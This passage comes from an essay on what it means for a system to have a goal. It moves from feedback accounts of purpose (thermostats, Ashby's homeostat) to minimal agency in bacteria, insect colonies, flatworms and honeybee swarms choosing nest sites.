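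The marble in a bowl is a harder case. Suppose the bowl is full of syrup, so that a displaced marble covers half the remaining distance to the bottom every second. Its distance from the bottom then obeys the same equation as the heater's temperature gap. A magnet pulling steadily sideways would hold the marble slightly off centre, just as the leaky room stays slightly cold. If the heater has a goal and the marble does not, the equation cannot explain the difference.

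The 1943 classification excludes the marble because its energy comes from whoever pushed it. That seems a poor reason, since having a supply of energy has little to do with being directed at anything. Rosenblueth and Wiener soon dropped this criterion.

### Too many goals, and missing ones

Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) argued that the definitions were far too broad. Under the 1943 definition of behaviour, even a motionless object exhibits behaviour if the things around it are moving. The three men also never defined "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship, and any process that ends leaves things in some relationship. A clockwork mouse that runs into a skirting board and stops has reached, under its own power, a definite position relative to the board. Taylor suspected that anyone who picks out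 one such end state as a machine's goal has tacitly relied on human purposes to do so.

Explaining purpose by feedback excludes a clockwork mouse, which never corrects its course, but less clearly excludes a marble rolling in a bowl. Taylor paraphrased negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. This description includes no goal, and a marble rolling up the side of the bowl comes close to satisfying it.

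Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year with the example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a driver. It would surely make very little difference to the man, because either car would turn when he did, like Ferrero's chasing dog. Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without speculating about what is inside the object.

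In the same reply, as Nahas notes, they allowed for passive purposeful behaviour and gave the compass as an example. This concedes a good deal to Taylor, because a compass needle swings back to north after a push much as the marble returns to the bottom of the bowl, and there is no more reason to think it has a goal.

They also complained that Taylor had not said what he took purpose to be. He then offered an account, close to the standard theory of action, in which purpose requires a belief and a desire but both can be unconscious. So even Taylor, a sharp early critic of the feedback theory, did not think that a goal has to be conscious.

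Another difficulty is that some goals do not exist. The 1943 definition refers to another object or event, and signals from the goal are supposed to steer the behaviour. But the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had observed in 1918 that a person can hunt for a pin when there is no pin to find. An absent pin cannot send signals to steer the search. Israel Scheffler raised this kind of problem against the feedback theory in 1959, along with the problem of goals that are never reached. A torpedo that runs out of fuel halfway to a ship never reaches a final condition in relation to it, although the torpedo seems to have been pursuing the ship until then.

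The best reply to the missing-pin objection is to place the goal in the searcher rather than in the environment. The heater's target is a setting, which works equally well in a room that never reaches 20 degrees. Someone hunting for a pin has some idea of what pins look like and stops when she sees a match. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes a related point, that people looking for mislaid car keys are guided by past experience and not by a future event. The reply works, but Rosenblueth and Wiener said an observer should not need to look inside the searcher to find the goal.

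Explaining why the ship was the stranded torpedo's goal requires a claim about what the torpedo would have done. It would have turned if the ship had turned, and with more fuel it would have hit the ship. But with a different rudder it would have hit the harbour wall, and nobody wants to say that the wall was its goal. One could specify that the torpedo must be in normal working order, but what counts as working order depends on what torpedoes are for, so this relies on the notion of purpose that feedback was supposed to explain.

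Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, remarked that critics and defenders alike had accepted feedback on more or less intuitive grounds, and that Taylor, Scheffler and others had objected mainly to the black-box method and the choice of the word "teleological". The original paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also describes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, which includes a snake striking at a frog. Nahas suggests that the paper uses the word in two ways, since a signal from the frog sets off the strike but no signal corrects it.

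The marble is another reason to define feedback. Its position determines the force on it, and the force changes its position, which forms a loop. If that counts as feedback, feedback is almost everywhere. If it doesn't, the reason must be that the marble, unlike the heater, has no separate mechanism for making corrections. That distinction is sensible, but to apply it, an observer must again examine the system's internal workings.

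### Telling the heater from the marble

The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel tried to describe goal-directed behaviour more exactly, using two features, persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it keeps to its goal despite disturbances by compensating for them. It is plastic if it can reach the same goal from different starting points or by different means. The human body has both features to a high degree. It stays near 37°C in the cold by shivering and narrowing the blood vessels near the skin, and in the heat by sweating. A heater with a thermostat is persistent, but it has only one means of reaching its goal.

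The marble passes both tests too, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side of the bowl. Nagel therefore added that the disturbance and the compensating change must be independent of each other, except for the link the system itself provides. The cold outside and a boiler's output meet this condition, because without a working thermostat any amount of cold can occur with any amount of heating. The marble's distance from the bottom and the force that pushes it back do not, because the slope of the bowl determines the force at each distance. Frankfurt's requirement that an adjustment have a different explanation from the interference it corrects has much the same effect.

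The best reason for treating the heater and the marble differently is probably that the heater has a separate part, the thermostat, which can be removed without changing the rest of the room. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. While the thermostat is working, the temperature determines the boiler's output as firmly as the slope of the bowl determines the force on the marble. Both links can also be broken, the first by cutting a wire and the second by flattening the bowl.

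In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the American control theorist William Powers (1978) argued that psychologists had misread engineers' diagrams of control systems by taking the "input" for a sensory stimulus. The input is the desired value, which the user sets, such as the number on a thermostat's dial. In an organism, nobody can set this value from outside. Powers called it the reference signal and said that "purpose" was another name for it.

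He also argued that control systems control what they sense, and that their output varies as much as it has to. Someone driving straight ahead in a gusty wind moves the steering wheel all the time. An observer who recorded only the wheel would see a jumble of movements, which make sense once one knows that the driver is keeping the car in the middle of the lane. Powers described the situation with two equations:

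output = *f*(input)

input = *g*(output) + *h*(disturbance).

The first describes the organism and the second its environment. Input and output depend on each other, so neither is simply the cause of the other, and the equations have to be solved together. The room settles when the heat added at each step equals the heat lost. If the loss is *L* degrees per step, then ½(20 − *T*) = *L*, which gives *T* = 20 − 2*L*. When the loss is 1 degree per step, the room settles 2 degrees short of 20. With a stronger heater that closed nine tenths of the gap at each step, it would settle about 1.1 degrees short. On Powers's account the purpose is 20 in both cases, and the shortfall shows only how weak the control is. Without any heater the room would lose another degree at every step, so even the weak heater opposes most of the disturbance.

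Powers applied the idea to experiments in which a volunteer has to keep a moving cursor on a mark. The experimenters call the distance between the cursor and the mark the error. But the volunteer could choose to hold the cursor slightly to one side, as a pilot who wants to lose height holds the artificial horizon above its centre mark. The experimenters would then record a constant error, even though the cursor was where she wanted it. They could only stop and persuade her to aim at the mark. In an ordinary experiment she does so from the start because they have asked her to, which makes it easy to overlook that they chose the goal and she adopted it.

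### Whose 20 degrees?

The philosopher Hans Jonas's main objection to the feedback theory concerned who a purpose belongs to. In 1953 he argued that the theory's proponents had confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. A thermostat serves the purpose of the person who wants a warm room, but in his view it has no purpose of its own.

Jonas considered someone steering a ship. The ship's instruments and rudder help keep it on course, but we readily say that the purpose is the helmsman's, not the ship's. If an automatic device takes over, those who define purpose by feedback must locate it in the whole arrangement of sensors, rudder and couplings. Jonas objected that staying on course is only a means of getting somewhere. If the helmsman is under orders, the purpose is his commander's, and if the commander is under orders too, the explanation has to continue until it reaches someone who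 wants something for its own sake.

Jonas similarly argued that a patient with purpose tremor who spills his water has failed because he wanted to drink it, whereas a torpedo that swings about and misses has failed only in the sense that somebody else wanted it to hit. He traced purpose to the need of living things to keep themselves going. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), he also held that the reality of purpose is grounded in lived experience, not in scientific explanation. That last claim is hard to accept as a general test, since it would give us little basis for judging creatures very unlike ourselves. But the distinction between serving a purpose and having one does not depend on it.

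Rosenblueth and Wiener's car example does not answer Jonas, because he was not asking how to predict the car's behavior. Powers remarks that the engineers of the 1930s had to study human controllers to copy them, so the analogy ran from people to machines. This helps explain why the theory fits people so well, but it does not answer Jonas either. He could agree and add that a machine that imitates someone pursuing a purpose need not be pursuing one itself.

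A more promising reply is that a goal's origin does not settle who has it now. A girl whose father taught her to care about winning at chess does want to win. But she could come to care less about winning, or decide to play for fun instead, whereas the heater will keep heating the room towards 20 degrees until somebody turns the dial. This difference suggests looking at a machine that can alter its own settings.

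### Ashby's homeostat

The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby built such a machine in the 1940s. He called it the homeostat, after homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for the body's ability to keep its internal conditions steady. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side. Each magnet's position controlled the electric current its unit sent to the others, so moving one magnet tended to move them all. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, a nudge to one magnet either died away or drove the magnets further and further out.

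Ashby then added a second loop. If a magnet swung beyond certain limits, a switch in its unit changed the connections to new values, which he had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch moved again every few seconds until the magnet stayed within the limits. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection, so that feedback that had been steadying a magnet began to push it outwards, the machine would run through new combinations until it found a stable one, which Ashby had not specified and did not need to know.

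The heater could have a second loop. Imagine an electrician has wired it backwards, so that it heats a warm room and cools a cold one. A separate device checks whether the room is between 17 and 23 degrees and, if it is not, changes the heater's settings at random until it is. Sooner or later this corrects the wiring. The device might also change the target. If the walls lose 1 degree per step, a target of 22 brings the room to rest at 20. A feedback loop has then given the heater a new goal without any awareness.

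This is a limited kind of goal-setting, because the device changed the target only to keep the room between 17 and 23, and it could not change those limits. Ashby likewise fixed the limits for the homeostat's magnets. Perry had distinguished the particular things an animal tries from the higher "propensity" that keeps it trying and determines what counts as success. He thought that talk of means and ends makes sense only where both are present. The homeostat has a crude version of this structure, but it selects only means, and it finds them by chance, without comparing the options or keeping a record of what worked last time.

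Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, thought that living things do more than this. In his view, an organism can respond to illness or a change in its surroundings by setting new norms for itself, whereas a machine keeps the purpose someone built into it. Adding a third loop to reset the limits of the second would not close this gap, because the third loop would need limits of its own. But people must also have some goals they did not choose, such as relieving thirst, so it can't count against the homeostat that it did not choose its most basic ones.

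A thirsty woman seems to differ from the homeostat because going without water is bad for her. Ashby once described an organism as a mechanism whose fundamental task is to keep itself alive, and compared this with keeping the dials on a ship within a certain range. Nahas objects that the ship's continued existence does not depend on its dials in that way. When one of the homeostat's magnets went out of bounds, a switch moved, but nothing bad happened to the machine.

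Suppose the householder dies in the autumn and no one turns the heating off. All winter the heater holds the empty room near 18 degrees, and the temperature recovers after each storm. Feedback explains this as well as it did when someone lived there. Treating 20 degrees as the heater's goal would help anyone predict the temperature, and some who take the intentional stance would say that having a goal involves nothing more. But nobody wants the room warm any longer, and its temperature doesn't matter to the heater.

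## Organisms, flocks and colonies as sources of their own goals

A bacterium that runs out of food dies, whereas the heater in the empty house would be no worse off if the room froze. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde based a definition of agency on this kind of difference. They drew its three conditions (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) from an ordinary description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment.

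### The three conditions

The individuality condition requires an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, because if every individual needed an observer to do this, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. The boundary of a small wheeled robot, by contrast, depends on whoever is studying it, who must decide whether the charging dock counts as part of the robot and can draw the line in different places for different purposes. Barandiaran and colleagues compare this with calling a table, lamp and computer a "workplace", a grouping that exists because somebody finds it useful.

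Living cells do this chemically. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives a scheme for a protocell, a simple precursor of living cells:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule. One turn of the cycle uses up one F, turns one A into two, and releases one W and one M. The M molecules assemble into a membrane that holds A, B and C together. Without it they would drift apart and the reactions would stop. The reactions and the membrane therefore maintain each other, whether or not anyone observes them.

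The 2009 definition describes such a system as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. Taken literally, this would count two unrelated bacteria as a single system, since every process depends on and enables others in its own cell. The definition should presumably require each process to depend, directly or indirectly, on all the others.

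Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of what it does. One might think that the source is whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. Nor is it enough to measure whose changes come first, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in nearly the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent modulates its interaction with the environment:

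d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*)

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each state changes depending on both. *Q* stands for the conditions under which the two interact, and *p* for those conditions that the agent can change. In the third equation, the agent's own state changes *p* for some period *T*. The diver uses her legs to go from standing to falling, and gravity then pulls her down. A gust of wind can also change the conditions of a bird's flight, so the asymmetry depends on the agent making such changes systematically and the environment making them only by accident. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their account of modulation is incomplete.

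The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease satisfies both of these conditions, but it is not something she does. According to the definition, it lacks normativity, because the movement is not subject to any norm that she generates. Unlike the law of gravity, a norm can be violated, as when a bacterium fails to find the sugar it needs. In the protocell, the cycle runs down if food enters too slowly and the cell bursts if it enters too fast, so some rates are good for the cell and others bad, regardless of what anyone wants from it. The normativity condition is meant to supply what Jonas found missing in the torpedo.

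A creature's need can also be met without the creature acting. When a cat pulls her kitten close to warm it, the kitten benefits but is not the source of the movement. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) reports Fred Cummins's objection that an observer could treat the cat and kitten as one system that keeps part of itself warm. This would bring back the observer's choice that the first condition was supposed to remove. Requiring the parts of a system to depend on each other would exclude the pair, because the cat can survive without the kitten.

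### How a bacterium finds sugar

*Escherichia coli* compares chemical concentrations over time, because its body, about two thousandths of a millimetre long, is too short to make much use of the difference in concentration between its two ends. It swims fairly straight for about a second, which biologists call a run, then tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new, largely random direction. If the concentration of an attractive chemical has been rising, the bacterium tends to swim for longer before tumbling.

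Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a related bacterium. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a solution with a higher but uniform concentration of an attractant, so the concentration changed over time but not from place to place. The bacteria swam smoothly for a while, as if heading up a slope in concentration, and then went back to their usual runs and tumbles.

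In chemotaxis, a bacterium can move toward the source of a chemical by swimming longer in good directions than in bad ones, without having to pick the right direction. Suppose it swims at 20 thousandths of a millimetre per second, for 1.5 seconds when heading toward the source and 1 second when heading away. After one run of each, it is 10 thousandths of a millimetre closer.

Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a messenger protein. With phosphate attached, the messenger makes the motors that drive the flagella, the cell's long propelling filaments, more likely to turn clockwise. When they do, the bundle of flagella comes apart and the cell tumbles. An attractant that binds to the receptors makes the enzyme less active, so less of the messenger carries phosphate and the cell runs for longer before it tumbles.

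With nothing else in place, a bacterium in a sugary drop would go on swimming smoothly and stop responding to differences. A slower process prevents this by adding small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. The tags make the enzyme more active again. If *m* is the number of tags, *a* the activity of the enzyme and *a*₀ its usual activity, a simplified version of the rule is

d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*).

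The number of tags stops changing only when *a* equals *a*₀. The leaky heater settled 2 degrees short because its output depended only on the present gap, but the tags keep accumulating as long as any gap remains. Activity therefore returns to its usual level at many different concentrations, leaving the bacterium ready to respond to the next change. The tags also serve as a memory of the past few seconds, which lets the bacterium detect whether the concentration is now higher or lower.

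The target of this feedback loop is a level of enzyme activity, not sugar. If the loop's set point were the bacterium's goal, the goal would be to maintain that level of activity. Sugar matters more on Barandiaran and colleagues' account, because the bacterium needs it to keep existing.

*E. coli* fits Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency imperfectly. They count chemotaxis as agency only when it depends on metabolism, and in a footnote they deny that a subsystem with a fixed norm of its own can supply the agent's regulation. But in 1969 Julius Adler found that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and that some chemicals attracted the bacteria even though they were of no use as food. The receptors respond to certain molecules whether or not the cell needs them. *E. coli* also has receptors that respond to its own energy supply, and those fit the definition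 better.

Adler's mutants also raise a difficulty about failure. Under the definition, a change in behaviour is adaptive only if it helps keep the system going, so a swim towards useless galactose does not seem to count as a failed action, or as an action at all. Tomczyk notes that it may be impossible to distinguish movements that miss their aim from movements that are dysfunctional. This is awkward for the theory because its norms were meant to allow for failure.

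### Agency or mechanism

The enzymes and motors explain each tumble, and DiFrisco and Gawne argue in *Biological agency* that nothing is left for the word "agency" to explain. Bacteria swim towards food because ancestors that did so left more descendants. On their view, apparent goals in nature are either results of natural selection or the mental representations of a few animals with complex brains. They point out that animals also tend reliably towards death from all sorts of starting points, yet nobody regards death as their goal. As with the leaky heater, observed behaviour alone does not settle which outcome is the goal.

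Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accepts that the boldest claims made for agency need strong support, but thinks DiFrisco and Gawne criticize a broad range of views. Many defenders of agency don't deny that mechanisms produce the behavior. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, compares a cheetah chasing a gazelle with an amoeba chasing a paramecium. In each case, if the prey had turned left, the hunter would have turned left too. The same goal explains both chases, even though the cheetah runs and the amoeba crawls, and a description of muscles would miss what they have in common.

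Barandiaran compares an organism's organisation to a flour sieve. Knowing the size of the holes is more useful for explaining which particles end up underneath than knowing the path of each particle. He argues that the organisation similarly selects among the small fluctuations inside the organism, except that here the sieve and the flour belong to the same system. The analogy shows that organisation can explain things that a list of particles does not, but a sieve has no goals, so the analogy doesn't yet show that the organisation is an agent.

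The dispute is partly about whether an organism's goals depend on its evolutionary history. Suppose an exact copy of an ordinary bacterium formed by chance a minute ago. It would have no ancestors and so no adaptations in the usual sense, but it would still starve without food. If its swimming is goal-directed, natural selection cannot be the reason. Selection explains why bacteria that swim this way exist, while self-maintenance explains what is at stake for a bacterium now. A biologist would probably want both explanations, but only self-maintenance helps establish whose goal it is.

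### Flocks, colonies and bodies

Life is sufficient but not necessary for minimal agency. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the interdependent processes could be habits or social practices as well as chemical reactions, so groups could also qualify. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (Stapleton and Froese, 2015) applies the three conditions to groups whose members are themselves agents.

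A flock of starlings holds together without a membrane. In 1987 Craig Reynolds produced realistic flocking on a computer with three rules: each simulated bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays close to them. Stapleton and Froese concede that a flock might therefore be an individual, and that it probably satisfies asymmetry, because it moves itself rather than just drifting. But they argue that it fails the normativity condition. A flock exists only while the birds follow the rules, so it can't be in trouble and do something about it.

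Real flocks, however, can evidently be more or less cohesive, and can recover. Michele Ballerini and colleagues reported in 2008 that each starling responds to its nearest six or seven neighbours, however far away they are. In their simulations, this kept flocks together better when a predator attacked. The verdict still seems right, but for a different reason. The birds are the ones that benefit from cohesion, and when they roost at dusk, the flock ceases to exist without anything having gone wrong. Barandiaran classes flocking as structural emergence, a pattern that arises lawfully from many interacting units. He contrasts it with organisational emergence, in which different parts do different jobs that keep the whole going.

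Stapleton and Froese point out that the members of an insect colony are too specialised to survive alone, that chemical markers distinguish them from outsiders, and that the colony raises its own replacements. The colony keeps its food supply and temperature within a range it can tolerate, and some members die defending it. Stapleton and Froese conclude that a colony arguably meets all three conditions.

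Temperature control allows a direct comparison with the heater. Honeybees keep their brood at roughly 35°C by shivering their flight muscles when it is cold and fanning their wings when it is hot. Julia Jones and colleagues (2004) found that colonies whose workers had many different fathers kept a steadier temperature than colonies whose workers shared one father. Workers with different fathers start fanning at different temperatures, so the response builds up gradually and is less likely to overshoot. No bee needs to have the colony's temperature as its goal. But unlike a heater in a cold room, the colony is harmed when its brood gets too cold, because it loses workers it depends on.

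Stapleton and Froese's one reservation is that a colony moves to a new nest only because each ant walks there. But a person crosses a room only because her muscle cells contract. Unlike the ants, her cells are attached to one another, but it is unclear why this should matter to any of the three conditions. A honeybee swarm on a branch belongs with the colonies rather than the starling flocks because it is a colony between nests, regardless of how it chooses the next one.

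Although the human body is clearly an individual with needs, Stapleton and Froese consider it a weaker case than the colony because its cells may not be agents. The body constrains what a cell does and can even cause it to destroy itself (apoptosis). If a cell acts only on the body's norms, the body may have absorbed its agency, in which case the body is an agent made of parts that are not agents. But Stapleton and Froese also suggest that, viewed up close, the body is simply the cell's environment, and the cell may still act as an agent within it.

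Some cells fit that answer well. Fulda describes neutrophils, white blood cells that chase bacteria much as an amoeba chases its prey, but do so to protect the body's health. A neutrophil seems a lot like a guard bee. It would be inconsistent to treat the bee's self-sacrifice as evidence that the colony is an agent and the cell's as evidence that the cell is not one, unless the two cases differ in some other relevant way. The colony comes closest to being an agent made of agents, but the body has the stronger claim to being an agent as a whole.

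### Levin's flatworms

The developmental biologist Michael Levin thinks that cells in a body pool their goals rather than lose them. A single cell regulates small, local matters such as its own chemistry. Many cells are connected by gap junctions, channels that let electrical current and small molecules pass between them. Levin argues that a network of cells connected this way can pursue a larger goal, such as growing a head of the right shape, and that cancer cells that drop out of the network go back to pursuing smaller goals.

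His best-known evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. In a 2017 study, Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut pieces from worms and soaked them for a few days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. The rest grew into normal-looking worms. When the team later cut these up in plain water, about a quarter of the pieces again grew two heads, although the octanol was long gone and the treatment does not edit genes. Levin concludes that the tissue stores a target shape in its electrical state, and that the treatment changed this target without changing the worm's visible anatomy.

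Critics can accept the result and still object that "target" only redescribes the mechanism. Blocking the junctions changed the tissue's electrical state, which changed where heads grew. DiFrisco and Gawne ask whether a stem cell that fails to develop and dies had death as its goal. One could similarly ask whether the two-headed worms reached a new target or missed the old one.

Someone could settle such a question about the heater by reading its dial. The equivalent for a worm would be to read its electrical state before cutting it and predict how many heads its pieces will grow. In the normal-looking worms the outcome depended partly on chance, so it is hard to say that they stored one definite target. The experiment does give good evidence of a lasting, alterable state that helps determine the shape of the body. It is reasonable to call this state a goal in the sense that 20 degrees is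 the heater's goal. But such a state isn't enough for minimal agency, because a two-headed worm can go on living, and nothing in the experiment shows that having one head is a norm that matters to the worm or its cells.

### Human groups

Tomczyk argues that some human groups can also meet the three conditions. The obvious obstacle is individuality. John Mingers objected that a group does not produce its members the way a cell produces its molecules, and that people can join, leave or belong to several groups at once. Dependence can also be one-sided, since a chess club needs its players but they would survive without it.

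The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications, rather than people, as the parts of a social system. A proposal leads to a reply, the reply leads to a decision, and later proposals refer back to that decision. A remark that nobody takes up produces no further communication, much as an isolated reaction runs down. Mingers objected that Luhmann had not explained how communications arise from the people who communicate.

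Tomczyk borrows Dave Elder-Vass's example of a group norm, in which the pressure to wait one's turn in a queue comes from the queue as a whole, not from any one person in it. She concedes that it is hard to find a goal for the queue itself. A goal is easier to find for groups that people set up for a purpose, but it seems to come from the founders, which raises Jonas's question about the helmsman again. Tomczyk concludes in favour of groups, though she adds that their living members enable them to meet the conditions.

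### Candles and self-destruction

If having goals comes from keeping oneself going, a candle flame looks like a counterexample. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the heat turns it to vapour, which burns and produces the heat to melt more wax. Yet, as *Living systems* notes, we do not say that the flame consumes the wax because it seeks to preserve its existence. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises a similar objection using autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up that reaction.

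Mossio and Bich (2017) reply that a circle of causes is necessary but not sufficient for a system to have its own purposes. The system must also constrain itself, roughly by producing the structures that channel its own activity, as a cell does when it makes its membrane. The flame does not meet this condition because it did not make the wick. Barandiaran adds that a tornado cannot do anything to keep itself going when the weather changes. The 2009 definition excludes the flame for the same reason. A flame draws in fresh air as it burns, but it cannot change what it does when the air runs short. Self-maintenance alone is therefore not sufficient for agency, and defenders of the definition need not claim that it is.

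Self-destruction is a harder problem, because it suggests that self-maintenance is not necessary for having a goal either. A person may take her own life deliberately and with a clear aim. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they bleed internally and die soon afterwards, while males kept from mating live longer. A honeybee that dies stinging an intruder helps maintain her colony, but male antechinuses have no colony. Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, adds addiction, which harms the addict, and play, which often has nothing to do with survival.

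One reply is that an animal maintains more than its body. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, connect an animal's goals to maintaining its whole organisation of perceiving and moving. On this kind of view, a smoker's habit sustains itself through each cigarette even as it damages her lungs. Djedovic doubts that anyone can yet explain what holds such a system together as clearly as they can for a cell. The reply also does little to explain suicide, which ends the habits along with the body.

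Djedovic prefers to separate a creature's goals from what is good for it. Someone who wants to get drunk has to drink the tequila, whether or not getting drunk is good for her. On this account, a goal is a state that a creature reliably reaches by adjusting what it does to what its surroundings offer. That definition alone would again attribute a goal to the heater, but Djedovic also requires the creature to be a living or lifelike system that maintains itself.

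Self-maintenance then determines which systems can have goals, but not what those goals are. This allows mating to be a goal of the male antechinus, which keeps itself alive for most of a year and then pursues mating until the effort kills it. But it also loses part of the explanation that made the bacterium a clear case. The bacterium's need for food explained why finding food was its own goal, and no such need explains why mating is the antechinus's own goal.

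## How a honeybee swarm decides without a decider

A honeybee swarm needs a home much as a bacterium needs food. If the bees move into a cavity that is too small, they can't store enough honey for the winter and the colony will probably starve. A swarm may contain 10,000 bees, and they all have to end up in the same tree, although most never inspect a site.

### From search to flight

*Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, by Seeley, Visscher and Passino, describes how the zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed bees dancing on the surface of a swarm. Dancers in a hive are usually foragers carrying nectar or pollen, but these bees carried neither, which suggested that they were scouts reporting nest sites. Foragers and scouts both perform the waggle dance, in which a bee runs forward while waggling her body, circles back and starts again. Other bees learn where to fly from the direction and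 length of the run.

According to *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues, 2017), a scout judges a cavity by features such as its volume, entrance size and height above the ground. A scout who discovers a site nearly always dances for it, but she dances longer and faster for a better one. Some of the bees who follow her dance then inspect the site themselves and dance in turn.

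Small differences in dancing can become large differences in support. Suppose each dancer for a roomy cavity recruits two new dancers before she stops, while each dancer for a mediocre cavity recruits only one. If both sites start with a single dancer, after five rounds the roomy cavity has 32 and the mediocre one still has one. Scouts stop dancing even for good sites, because each bee dances less after every trip until she gives up. A site whose dancers fail to replace themselves therefore loses its support without any bee having to learn that a better site exists.

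The choice is made when enough scouts are at one site at the same time, a number biologists call a quorum. Scouts then return to the cluster and make a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Scouts respond to the number of bees at the site, so piping can begin while a few scouts are still dancing for other sites. The whole swarm takes off soon afterwards.

A tie between two sites would be dangerous at this point because a swarm has only one queen. If equal numbers of scouts favour each site, the swarm may never leave the branch, or it may split in the air. Bidari, Peleg and Kilpatrick (2019) point out in *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* that foragers, by contrast, can divide themselves among several food sources, because all the food comes back to one hive.

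### Head-butts against rival dancers

Biologists used to think that swarms avoid such ties mainly because scouts lose interest in their sites. Seeley et al. (2011) found that scouts also interrupt one another. Researchers already knew that a forager who has been in danger at a food source gives bees dancing for it a stop signal, which is a head-butt with a brief vibration. Seeley's team recorded 40 dancing scouts up close and found the same signal in swarms. Twenty-three of these dancers received a total of 109 stop signals, and they quit dancing on average 36 seconds after the first one.

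A single signal rarely ended a dance, but in 109 more dances, from three other swarms, the signals clustered towards the end. Long dances did not attract many signals midway through, though they should have if signals and endings had merely both become more likely as a dance went on. Seeley et al. concluded that a build-up of signals made the bees stop dancing.

To find out which scouts were signalling to which, researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nesting cavities and set out two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow, then filmed the dancers and followed them with a microphone. While each swarm was still choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts who had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts who had visited their own. The numbers of marked scouts could not explain this difference.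 Neuroscientists call such mutual suppression between rivals cross-inhibition.

The pattern changed once piping began. Dancers received 185 signals from the other side and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts on each side. Ending all dancing is useful at that stage because it helps keep the scouts on the cluster for the flight.

Two further swarms had only one box to consider. If bees use stop signals mainly against rivals, the signals should be less common in these swarms. Before piping they were, with 26 per cent of dancers receiving any, compared with 66 per cent in the swarms with two boxes. After piping, the figures were 86 per cent with one box and 77 per cent with two.

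This is good evidence about who signals to whom, although it comes from only four swarms. The evidence that the signals stop the dances is less direct because it rests on timing. Bell, Hsiung and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* by playing artificial stop signals to foragers dancing in hives. The signals shortened dances more in large colonies than in small ones when the cutoff between them was 1,200 visible bees, but the difference disappeared at cutoffs of 1,000 and 1,500, so the result doesn't settle much.

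Nobody knows how a scout recognises a rival. She may read the location from the rival's dance or notice an unfamiliar smell. But she doesn't need to know that the other site is worse, or to have visited it.

### Two equal sites

Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, put these behaviours into an equation for *x*<sub>i</sub>, the share of scouts committed to site *i*:

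d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = γ<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>u</sub> − α<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>u</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> β<sub>ji</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>

Here *x*<sub>u</sub> is the share of scouts not committed to any site. Site *i* gains uncommitted scouts through discovery, at rate γ, and loses supporters through abandonment, at rate α. Recruitment, at rate ρ, requires a committed scout to meet an uncommitted one, so it depends on both shares. The last term sums the effect of stop signals over every rival site *j*. Scouts for those sites give the signals to supporters of site *i*, which sends them back to the uncommitted pool at rate β.

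Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, used the equation to study a choice between two sites. They assumed that scouts discover and recruit to a site at a rate equal to its quality *v*, and abandon it at a rate of 1/*v*. The stop-signal rate β is the same for both sites. Suppose that sites A and B are equally good and that A happens to gain a small lead. When scouts for A meet scouts for B, both sites lose supporters at the same rate, so the stop signals cancel when we subtract one equation from the other. Discovery cancels too, which leaves

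d(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>)/d*t* = (*v* *x*<sub>u</sub> − 1/*v*)(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>).

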